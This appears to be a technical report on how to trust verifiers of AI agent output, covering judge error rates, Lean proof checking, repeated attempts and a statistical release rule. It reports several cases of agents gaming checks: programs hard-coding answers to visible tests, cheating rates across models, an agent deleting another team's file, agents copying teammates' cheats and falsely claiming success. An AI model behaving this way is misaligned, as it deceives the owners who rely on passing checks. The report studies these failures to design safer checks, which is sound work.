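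A verifier's error rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when a judge's errors depend on the records it reads, its error rates can't in general be carried over to a different agent. The paper's method hasn't yet been tested on live judges, but the judge supplied with WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing tasks, provides a practical example. It originally agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues tested it with a different underlying model and on a different agent's work in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), and it agreed with human labels on 67% of one set of runs and 48% of another. The labelling rules also differed, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

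### Agents that use a computer

Judging a web or desktop agent is harder than judging a text answer, because the evidence is spread over many screens and may disappear from view. An agent may type the right text into a document but never save it. It may also report that it has finished after doing only part of the job.

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge. The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria for the task and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The table gives results on 106 web-browsing runs that outside annotators had labelled. The last column applies the earlier formula, again assuming that 60% of candidates are right.

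| Judge and underlying model | Wrong runs passed | Right runs rejected | Chance that a passed run is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 69% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 81% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 77% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 80% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 93% |

With a newer model, the two older judges passed fewer wrong runs but rejected more right ones. The Universal Verifier passed the fewest wrong runs but rejected nearly a third of the right ones, which suits an owner for whom releasing a wrong result is much worse than having no result.

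The Universal Verifier's false-pass rate was only 1% on another set of 140 runs, but its developers had tried out successive versions on that set, so the 8% based on the outside annotators' labels is a better guide to new work. Even 8% can be too high when the agent usually fails. The published rates imply that only about one in six of the 106 runs succeeded. At that success rate, a little over 60% of the runs the Universal Verifier passes have actually succeeded, compared with only about 22% for WebVoyager's original judge.

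The human labels also contain errors. When annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier had pointed out failures they had missed, though some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had experts label web-agent runs and found that no AI judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Fixed rules recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. But Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that those experts had labelled successful and disagreed with eight of the labels.

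Better evidence reduces false passes. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can open files and query databases after an agent has finished, to check the agent's claim that the task is complete. In three test environments, a judge that looked only at the recorded run passed 15% to 28% of failed runs, while VeriCUA passed 5% to 14% but gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of all runs. It also failed to reject about 20% of the agents' false reports of success.

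Sun and colleagues also compared ways of adding a further check. Repeating the same kind of inspection brought modest gains. Replacing one of the repeats with an inspection of screenshots and images improved agreement with the reference labels and allowed more verdicts, with the same number of passes. The two-check calculation predicts this, since a check based on new evidence is less likely to repeat the first check's mistakes.

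### Proof checkers

Among verifiers, proof checkers come closest to never passing a wrong candidate. In Lean, one such checker, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and any extra assumptions in the file.

The remaining risk is mostly in the theorem's statement. Someone has to translate the original theorem into Lean, and the kernel doesn't check whether the translation means the same thing. Lean's conventions can cause mistakes. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0. A translator may also leave out a necessary assumption or add assumptions that contradict each other. Contradictory assumptions make the theorem trivially true,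 because they can never all hold.

Such mistakes are common in collections of formal problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automated checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them the software proved there was a fault, for example by finding a counterexample. Many of the versions overlap and many warnings are only possible faults, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

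Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, give a clearer figure for errors in expert work. They translated the main theorems of 50 papers by hand over ten months and reviewed each translation in depth. They then asked two AI models to look for errors, and the models found mistakes that the human review had missed in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues fixed the mistakes before release and know of no others.

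AI systems make translation errors too, and can fail to notice their own. In *Magenta* (2026), a model translated 30 competition problems into Lean many times. About two thirds of the statements were valid Lean, but an AI judge rejected 67% of those because they didn't match the original problem. In *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a library of formal results in statistical learning theory, three faulty statements passed several rounds of checking by the AI itself before a person found them by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that a human review each statement before anyone tries to prove it.

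Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes this approach in a benchmark of open mathematical conjectures. An expert reviewed every statement that Epoch's software had translated, and Epoch accepts a solution only if the proof also passes Comparator, a strict checker from Lean's developers. The benchmark's other statements come from an established library, but translations there can also be wrong. By October 2026, volunteers and staff had merged 511 corrections to translations in the library, which then held 3,604 statements.

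A checked theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial with a written proof that factorised it wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A user who took this as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken.

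The same issue arises with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Lean confirms the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found places where the Lean version and the paper differ. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. Readers can rely on Lean for the theorem, but they still have to check any step of the paper they want to build on.

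Faults in the checker itself are rarer, but they do occur. Lean's release note of July 2026 describes a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even by Comparator. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that bug, but the person who discovered the bug also showed that one proof could exploit it and a separate fault in nanoda at the same time. Both faults have now been fixed.

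### When the agent works to satisfy the check

That attack on two checkers shows a weakness in the calculation at the start of this section. A false-pass rate measures how often a verifier misses the kinds of mistake in the sample used to estimate the rate. If an agent starts looking for outputs that pass, it will make different mistakes, and more of them will get through. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines such "reward hacking" as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For instance, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

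In the earlier example, 80 of 400 wrong candidates passed. Suppose the agent tailors 100 of the 400 to the verifier, and all of those pass. The other 300 pass at the old rate of 20%, so 160 wrong candidates now pass, and the share of passing candidates that are right drops from 87.7% to 78.1%. If the agent tailors all 400, the share falls to 58.8%. That is slightly below the 60% that were right before any check, so the owner no longer learns anything useful from a pass. Training or instructions that reward passing are enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and repeated attempts can have a similar effect.

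Agents vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's name is not a reliable guide, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

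These rates can't be used directly in the calculation because they are shares of all runs, while the calculation uses the share of wrong candidates that the agent has tailored to the verifier. Gray Swan also counts cheating other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Still, the rates vary enough that a team should remeasure its verifier's false-pass rate whenever it changes the model.

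The UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated without being prompted to. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). These are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. Asking the models afterwards was not a good substitute for monitoring, because they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

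Cheating can also inflate the starting share of correct candidates. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solve benchmark tasks with information they shouldn't have had, including on SWE-bench Verified. If a team takes its 60% starting share from a benchmark where the agent found some of the answers, the agent will do worse on new work, and a pass from the verifier will be weaker evidence that the output is right than the team thinks.

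A hidden check is harder to exploit because an agent can't tailor a program to tests it has never seen, as long as it can't find them and nobody gives it the test results as feedback.

Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so an owner should remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of leaving them there with a warning. If several agents can read each other's work, their agreement on a passing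 answer isn't independent evidence that it is right.

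## Why repeated attempts weaken a pass

In the calculations so far, each candidate had one chance to pass. In practice, an agent whose first candidate fails usually tries again, and the system releases the first candidate that passes. On an infeasible task, each additional attempt therefore increases the overall chance of a false pass.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent submits independent candidates for an infeasible task to a verifier that passes 5% of wrong candidates. The verifier rejects any one of them 95% of the time, but it rejects ten in a row only 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 60% of the time. The chance of a false release within ten attempts is therefore 40%, and within twenty it is 64%. For *N* attempts and a false-pass rate of *b*, the chance is

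1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Cho and Sun compare this with "p-hacking", in which a researcher keeps testing the data until a result looks significant. Their general result doesn't require the attempts to be independent. Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be a minimum chance of a misleadingly good score on attempt *t* at an infeasible task, whatever happened on the earlier attempts. A rule that releases the first good-looking score then makes a false release within *T* attempts with a probability of at least

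1 − exp(−(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c<sub>T</sub>*)).

At 5% per attempt, this gives 39% for ten attempts, just below the exact figure. If attempts are unlimited and the minimum is any fixed number above zero, the sum grows without limit and a false release is certain to happen eventually. A stricter verifier only delays it; at a false-pass rate of 0.1%, the chance reaches 50% after about 700 attempts.

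The risk doesn't grow if the new attempts are copies of the old ones, because a test suite normally gives the same program the same result every time. On the pattern-matching problem described earlier, for example, the score never changed. Real agents fall somewhere between repeating their earlier attempts and starting afresh.

On their 30 infeasible tasks, Cho and Sun tried three simple stopping rules with up to ten attempts. Releasing once the model was confident enough in its own text produced 23 false releases. Waiting for the test score to settle at a high level produced seven, and releasing the first program with a perfect score on the open tests produced two. Those two came at attempt 3.5 on average, compared with 1.4 for the same rule's releases on feasible tasks. Two cases are weak evidence, but a simple calculation predicts the same pattern.

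### Why late passes are less reliable

When an agent makes independent attempts at a single task, its first pass is equally trustworthy whether it comes on the first attempt or the tenth. By the tenth attempt the agent has had more chances to get lucky, but the verifier checks that candidate exactly as it would have checked the first.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. The probability of releasing a right candidate within *N* attempts is

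(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the share of passes that are right, and it doesn't depend on *N*. The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which rises with *N*. More attempts therefore bring the success rate closer to *a*/*s* but never above it.

Easier tasks pass early, so the tasks that remain after several failed attempts are mostly ones the agent can't do. A late pass is therefore more likely than an early one to have come from such a task.

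In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, 700 are feasible and 300 are infeasible. Half of all attempts at the feasible tasks are correct. The verifier passes every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones.

1. On the first attempt, 350 of the feasible tasks produce a right candidate, which passes. The other 350 produce a wrong one, and 17.5 of those pass on average.
2. The 300 infeasible tasks produce 15 false passes.
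3. In total 382.5 candidates pass and 32.5 of them are wrong, a failure rate of 8.5%.
4. The tasks left for a second attempt are 332.5 feasible and 285 infeasible. Infeasible tasks made up 30% of the original batch, but they are 46% of what remains.

After four failed attempts, 87% of the remaining tasks are infeasible. The table continues the calculation for different limits on the number of attempts.

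| Attempts allowed | Right releases | Wrong releases | Failure rate among releases | Failure rate for passes on the last permitted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 33 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 516 | 55 | 9.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 595 | 73 | 10.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 651 | 100 | 13.4% | 42% |
| 10 | 666 | 154 | 18.7% | 96% |
| 20 | 667 | 226 | 25.3% | Over 99% |

Raising the limit from five attempts to twenty adds 16 correct releases and 125 false ones. With no limit, every infeasible task would end in a false release, and the failure rate would reach a third.

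The last column matters most for choosing a limit. With the earlier costs of 150 for a wrong release and 30 for a missing result, the cut-off is 16.7%. The owner should stop after two attempts, because passes on the third are wrong 18% of the time. A limit of five attempts would keep the overall share of wrong releases at 13.4%, below the cut-off, but only because the reliable early passes offset the bad late ones. If a wrong release costs 20 times as much as a missing result, the cut-off is 4.8%, and even a pass on the first attempt is too risky to release.

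### The 2024 resampling experiments

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each problem's small original test suite served as the verifier, and a much larger suite served as the oracle. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

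Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so the models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave a right release a value of 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong release a penalty between 0 and 8. They did not count computing time. When the penalty was four times the value of a right release, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero. However, the share of wrong passes rose much more slowly with extra attempts for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers found no obvious reason for the difference.

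They attribute this to the mix of easy and hard tasks, which they also modeled using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In that model, 58% of tasks are easy. The agent gets 87% of attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests pass a quarter of all wrong programs. A pass is then wrong about 4% of the time on an easy task and 63% of the time on a hard one. If the owner doesn't know which kind of task it was, a pass on the first attempt has a 16% chance of being wrong, and a pass on the second has a 42% chance. Late passes can therefore be poor evidence even when no task is impossible for the agent.

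### What newer models and verifiers change

Iyengar reanalysed the 2024 data along with other public results and found that stronger models had higher false-pass rates on HumanEval+, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the false-pass rate is a share of wrong attempts, while the earlier rate is a share of passes. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the weak model produces 100 right passes and 13.5 wrong ones, so 12% of its passes are wrong. The strong model produces 900 right passes and 31 wrong ones, so only 3.3% of its passes are wrong, even though the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes.

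A stronger model therefore makes the average pass more reliable, but it doesn't make repeated attempts safe. If the 31% rate also held on infeasible tasks, five independent attempts would produce at least one false release 84% of the time.

Iyengar also studied an agent on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that an AI verifier scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good patches and the agent could not try again. The paper's planning method therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. But the share of issues solved treats releasing no patch and releasing a wrong patch as equally bad. Without the filter, 67.5% of released patches were wrong, so an owner who would be harmed by a wrong patch may still need the filter on the first attempt.

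Asking more judges about the same candidate doesn't reliably solve the problem. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. On those problems, taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of one barely changed the success rate. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

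*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty among newer coding agents on much larger jobs. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can run tests of each feature, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible ones.

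More searching didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the worst cases often became worse. On one task, an agent using OpenAI's Codex wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones, and the search procedure selected it because its visible score was higher.

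Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed when combined. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also distinguishes deliberate tricks from ordinary mistakes, since either can lead a program to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. In both cases, the owner is deciding whether to release a program that is wrong.

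### When more attempts do help

If the verifier never passes a wrong candidate, the failure rate stays at zero and extra attempts can only add correct releases. In the example above, reducing the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.1% would keep the failure rate below 1% for up to twenty attempts. As a rough guide, the verifier works almost as well as a perfect one while the false-pass rate multiplied by the number of attempts is small.

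*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the optimistic case for repeated attempts. An open model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, rose from 15.9% to 56% when it had 250 attempts per issue instead of one. Repeated attempts also let a small model beat GPT-4o's single-attempt score on formal proofs, where a proof checker decides whether each proof is valid. The proof result is stronger evidence because, on the software issues, the same tests selected the patches and scored them, so any false passes counted as successes.

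Without an automatic check, most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappeared. When attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best selection method chose a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

This problem remains in 2026. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models choose among their own candidates and found that, even with more computing time, accuracy levelled off below what a perfect selector would reach. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) concludes that its agents would gain more from better selection than from more attempts.

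Better checking can raise the limit. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks a search question into smaller questions and checks each answer against evidence. On a benchmark of difficult searches, its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, while a rival method stopped improving after twelve.

### Revision with feedback

The calculations above assume that each attempt starts from scratch, but many agents see which tests failed and revise their work. Revision can fix a nearly correct candidate, but it can also teach the agent what the verifier checks. If feedback raised the false-pass rate on an infeasible task from 5% to 10% after the first attempt, the chance of a false release within five attempts would rise from 23% to 38%.

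Studies often compare revision with making no second attempt, so any benefit of the extra try is counted as a benefit of the feedback. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), for instance, revision beat the first attempt in all 30 comparisons, but those comparisons can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the additional attempts.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of retrying from the effect of feedback in small coding models. After a failure, a model received either the original problem alone or the problem with its failed program and test results. With up to eight retries, the smallest model solved 74.9% of problems by starting afresh and 68.8% with feedback. The largest, with seven billion parameters, solved 82.0% and 81.0% respectively, effectively a tie. Models that saw their failed program returned a near-copy of it in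 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts improved, so these results don't show that feedback is useless to a strong agent. Arimbur (2026) tested seven larger models in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* and found that revising with error messages helped all of them, and that for the more capable ones it compared favourably with fresh attempts. However, the same tests supplied the error messages and decided the final score, so the experiment couldn't detect false passes.

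### Limits, records and unseen checks

Several studies support a low limit on attempts. Two rounds of revision produced 76% to 95% of the total gain in Arimbur's experiments, and Verma found that about half of the gain came by the second retry. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, reports that one to three rounds are most useful, after which results level off or get worse. *TDD-Agent* (2026) also recommends a moderate limit.

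Each week, the payments company Stripe merges over a thousand code changes written by unattended agents and reviewed by people, according to Stripe's *Minions*. The agents must stop after one full run of the automated tests and an optional second run, according to a reader's notes on the second part of that account, also titled *Minions*.

No single limit on attempts suits every agent. An owner can use past runs with known outcomes to find how often passes on the first attempt, the second attempt and so on turned out to be wrong. The limit should be the last attempt before that rate crosses the cut-off set by the costs. If useful results need hundreds of attempts, the owner needs a better verifier as well as a higher limit. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI-driven discovery, similarly finds that checking effort should increase as new valid results become rarer.

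A limit on attempts works only if every attempt is counted. Someone who restarts a five-attempt run three times has allowed twenty attempts. Eight agents working in parallel, with the first passing result accepted, have made at least eight. The release record should therefore include failed runs and discarded candidates as well as the final pass. Without the count, a reviewer can't distinguish a first-attempt pass from a tenth-attempt pass, which in the example are wrong 8.5% and 96% of the time, respectively.

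The owner should also keep some checks that the agent never sees. Adding more visible tests does not reliably replace them. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

An unseen check works best as a final gate, used once per task. Suppose it passes every correct candidate and 20% of the wrong ones that have already passed the visible check. It then lowers the failure rate in the earlier example, with up to twenty attempts, from 25.3% to 6.3%. Letting the agent continue until a candidate passes both checks adds about 26 correct releases and about 16 wrong ones per 1,000 tasks. That is worthwhile only if a wrong release is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a missing result. These figures also assume that the agent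 learns nothing from being rejected. If it does, the owner needs a new unseen check.

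## A release rule for agents that try many times

Limiting attempts reduces false releases by ending the search early. Cho and Sun propose a rule that lets the agent continue but requires more than one good score. After each turn, the rule ranks the new score against the scores of past failures and updates a running total of evidence. It releases the current candidate once the evidence is strong enough. The owner chooses a maximum error rate, α (alpha). If the rule's main assumption holds, the chance of releasing anything on an infeasible task is at most α, no matter how many turns the agent takes.

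### Ranking a score against past failures

The owner first builds a reference pool of failures that looked good:

1. Run the agent on past tasks of the same kind and score every candidate with the verifier.
2. Use the oracle to find the wrong candidates.
3. Keep the wrong candidates with the highest scores.

In the MBPP+ experiment, Cho and Sun had 309 wrong programs and kept the top 55% by score, which gave them the pool of 170 described earlier. On a new task, the rule does the following after each turn:

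1. Count how many of the *n* pool scores are at least as high as the new score, and calculate *p* = (1 + that number)/(*n* + 1).
2. Turn *p* into a multiplier, which is above 1 if *p* is small and below 1 if *p* is large.
3. Multiply the running evidence, which starts at 1, by that number.
4. Release the current candidate if the evidence has reached 1/α. Otherwise continue, and abstain after the last permitted turn.

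Here *p* measures how unusual a score would be for a failure, whereas in the cost calculations it meant the probability that the candidate is wrong.

The multiplier is *c* × *p*<sup>−0.7</sup>, with a cap so that one extremely small *p* can't decide everything. The constant *c* makes the average multiplier exactly 1 when all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A cap of 10 on *p*<sup>−0.7</sup> gives *c* = 0.406 and reproduces the multipliers in the published examples:

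| Open tests passed | Pool failures scoring at least as high | *p* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 24 | 25/171 = 0.146 | 1.56 |
| 29 of 30 | 36 | 37/171 = 0.216 | 1.19 |
| 26 of 30 | 50 | 51/171 = 0.298 | 0.95 |
| Fewer than any program in the pool | 170 | 171/171 = 1 | 0.41 |

Even a perfect score multiplies the evidence by only 1.56, because 24 of the 170 failures also had perfect scores. With α at 0.10, the evidence has to reach 10. Five perfect scores bring it to 9.2 and six to 14.4, so in this setting the rule effectively requires about six perfect scores. A single very low score cancels about two perfect ones. After two very low scores, even eight perfect ones aren't enough, so the rule can't release anything within ten turns.

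The result depends heavily on which failures are in the pool. If the pool had included all 309 wrong programs, a perfect score would have had a *p* of 25/310, or 0.081, and a multiplier of 2.37, so three perfect scores would have been enough. The additional failures are easy ones with low scores. They provide little information about how often a wrong program looks right, but they make every high score seem rarer.

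Cho and Sun tested several pools on a separate set of tasks. If a pool is strict enough, at most 20% of wrong programs should get a *p* of 0.20 or less. The share was 42% with all 309 failures in the pool, 22% with the top 65% of them, and 11% with the top 55%, so they chose the top 55%.

### Why the rule can check after every turn

The running evidence is meant to be an *e-process*, a measure that stays valid however often someone checks it. An e-process starts at 1 and never goes below zero. The hypothesis being tested here is that the task is infeasible. If that is true, the expected value of the e-process after the next turn is no higher than its current value, whatever has happened so far.

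Statisticians often explain this in terms of gambling. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a 2022 survey of these methods, describes the simplest kind of e-process as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. The gambler starts with one unit and stakes everything on each turn. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Reaching ten units is therefore a reason to doubt the hypothesis. The evidence can also fall, because gamblers can lose money even when the odds favour them.

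By Ville's inequality (1939), if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the evidence *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching ten units. The expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches ten units with probability *P*, those cases alone contribute at least 10*P* to the expected wealth, so *P* can't be more than 1/10.

Ordinary significance tests don't allow this kind of monitoring because they lose their guarantees when someone uses the results so far to decide whether to stop, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains. Releasing the first good score fails for the same reason. *Safe Testing* (2019) develops tests that avoid this problem, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same inequality to decide when a language model should stop reasoning.

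Multiplying evidence this way is valid only if each multiplier is fair given everything that came before, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) states. Fair multipliers usually come from comparing how likely each score is on a feasible task and on an infeasible one. Cho and Sun can't do that, because the agent reacts to earlier results and nobody knows the probabilities of its next score. They use the pool of failures instead, so the multipliers are fair only if the pool is a strict enough comparison.

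### Two runs, turn by turn

The Armstrong-number problem (Mbpp/598) and the pattern problem (Mbpp/74) show how the evidence builds up. On the Armstrong problem, the agent's first program was wrong, but all its later programs were right and got perfect scores. On the pattern problem, its score stayed at 29 out of 30.

| Turn | Evidence, Armstrong problem | Evidence, pattern problem |
|---|---|---|
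| 1 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 13.6 (release) | 3.3 |
| 8 | – | 3.9 |
| 9 | – | 4.6 |
| 10 | – | 5.5 (abstain) |

With α at 0.10, the rule released a correct program for the Armstrong problem on turn 7, five turns after the first correct one. It released nothing for the pattern problem, because 5.5 is below the threshold of 10.

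The rule is especially likely to withhold solutions that arrive late. Suppose an agent scores poorly for five turns, so that the evidence is no higher than 1, and then writes a correct program on turn 6. Even five perfect scores in a row can't raise the evidence above 9.2 by turn 10, so the rule abstains. The earlier calculation of failure rates by attempt gives some support for withholding late passes, since they come mostly from infeasible tasks, but the rule will also withhold correct solutions that took the agent a long time to find.

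### Results on 178 coding tasks

Cho and Sun tested the rule with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model from 2024 with seven billion parameters, on 178 tasks that each ask for one short Python function. By the working definition, 148 of the tasks were feasible and 30 were infeasible. Both the model and the tasks are small by 2026 standards.

They compared the rule with the three simpler rules from the discussion of repeated attempts. In the table, "entropy" is the rule based on the model's confidence. "Stability" is the rule that requires a settled score, meaning two consecutive scores of at least 80% that differ by no more than one test. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

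| Rule | Releases on 30 infeasible tasks (all wrong) | Releases on 148 feasible tasks | Wrong releases on feasible tasks | Average turn of release, feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 23 (77%) | 116 (78%) | 14 | 2.0 |
| Stability | 7 (23%) | 138 (93%) | 4 | 2.5 |
| First perfect score | 2 (7%) | 147 (99%) | 4 | 1.4 |
| Evidence, α = 0.20 | 1 (3%) | 119 (80%) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Evidence, α = 0.10 | 0 | 114 (77%) | 0 | 6.3 |
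| Evidence, α = 0.05 | 0 | 110 (74%) | 1 | 7.2 |

At α = 0.10, the evidence rule made no wrong releases, though 30 infeasible tasks are too few to confirm a 10% limit. The entropy rule was nearly as likely to release a program on an infeasible task as on a feasible one, so the model's confidence was almost no help in predicting whether it could solve the problem.

The closest competitor is the simplest rule. Releasing the first perfect score produced 143 right releases and six wrong ones, compared with 114 and none for the evidence rule at α = 0.10. The evidence rule therefore gave up 29 right results to prevent six wrong releases, or about five for each. With the earlier costs of 150 units for the harm of a wrong release and 30 for a missing result, there is almost nothing between them:

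- First perfect score: 6 × 180 + 29 × 30 = 1,950 units.
- Evidence rule: 64 × 30 = 1,920 units.

If a wrong release does 20 times as much harm as a missing result, the evidence rule is clearly better, with a total of 1,920 compared with 4,650. But it needs more computing time. It used about 1,350 turns on the 178 tasks, while the first-perfect-score rule used about 500. These figures count all ten turns whenever a rule abstains.

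The rule needs a fairly detailed verifier. With 20 open tests instead of 30, it released on 65% of feasible tasks at α = 0.10, after nine turns on average. With ten tests it released nothing, because too many failures in the pool had perfect scores. The results also depend on the exponent in the multiplier. When Cho and Sun raised it from 0.7 to 0.9, the rule released on 82% of feasible tasks, after 4.4 turns on average, but it also made a false release on turn 9. With an exponent of 0.3, it released nothing at α = 0.10. They compared these exponents on the same 178 tasks, so 0.7 may not be the best choice for other tasks.

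### When a wrong program keeps its high score

The guarantee assumes that on an infeasible task, whatever happened on earlier turns, the next score is no more likely to be high than a score drawn at random from the pool. Cho and Sun call this "failure-side calibration dominance". In their experiment, the chance of a perfect score on any turn of an infeasible task must therefore be at most 24/170 (14%), and the chance of passing at least 29 tests must be at most 36/170 (21%).

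An agent that repeats itself breaks this assumption. Suppose it writes a wrong program that passes all 30 open tests and keeps submitting it. The tests haven't changed, so the chance of another perfect score is 100%, not 14%. The rule still counts each repeat as new evidence, multiplying the total by 1.56 each time, and releases the wrong program on turn 6.

The experiment contains a milder example. Under the assumption, ten scores in a row of 29 or more would occur in fewer than one in a million infeasible tasks, yet they occurred on the pattern problem, one of only 30. The evidence there reached 5.47 on turn 10, passing the threshold of 5 for α = 0.20 and causing the only false release in the table at that setting. At α = 0.10, the rule withheld the program only because the run ended after ten turns. Four more turns at the same score would have taken the evidence past the threshold of 10.

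The test that Cho and Sun used to choose the pool can't detect this. It counted how many of 88 programs from ten infeasible tasks had a small *p*, without considering which run each came from. Ten of the 88 had perfect scores, which would do little harm if they were spread across the ten tasks. But if all ten came from one task, the rule would have released a wrong program on turn 6, and the count would have been the same. A better check is to run the whole rule on past infeasible tasks and count how often it releases something.

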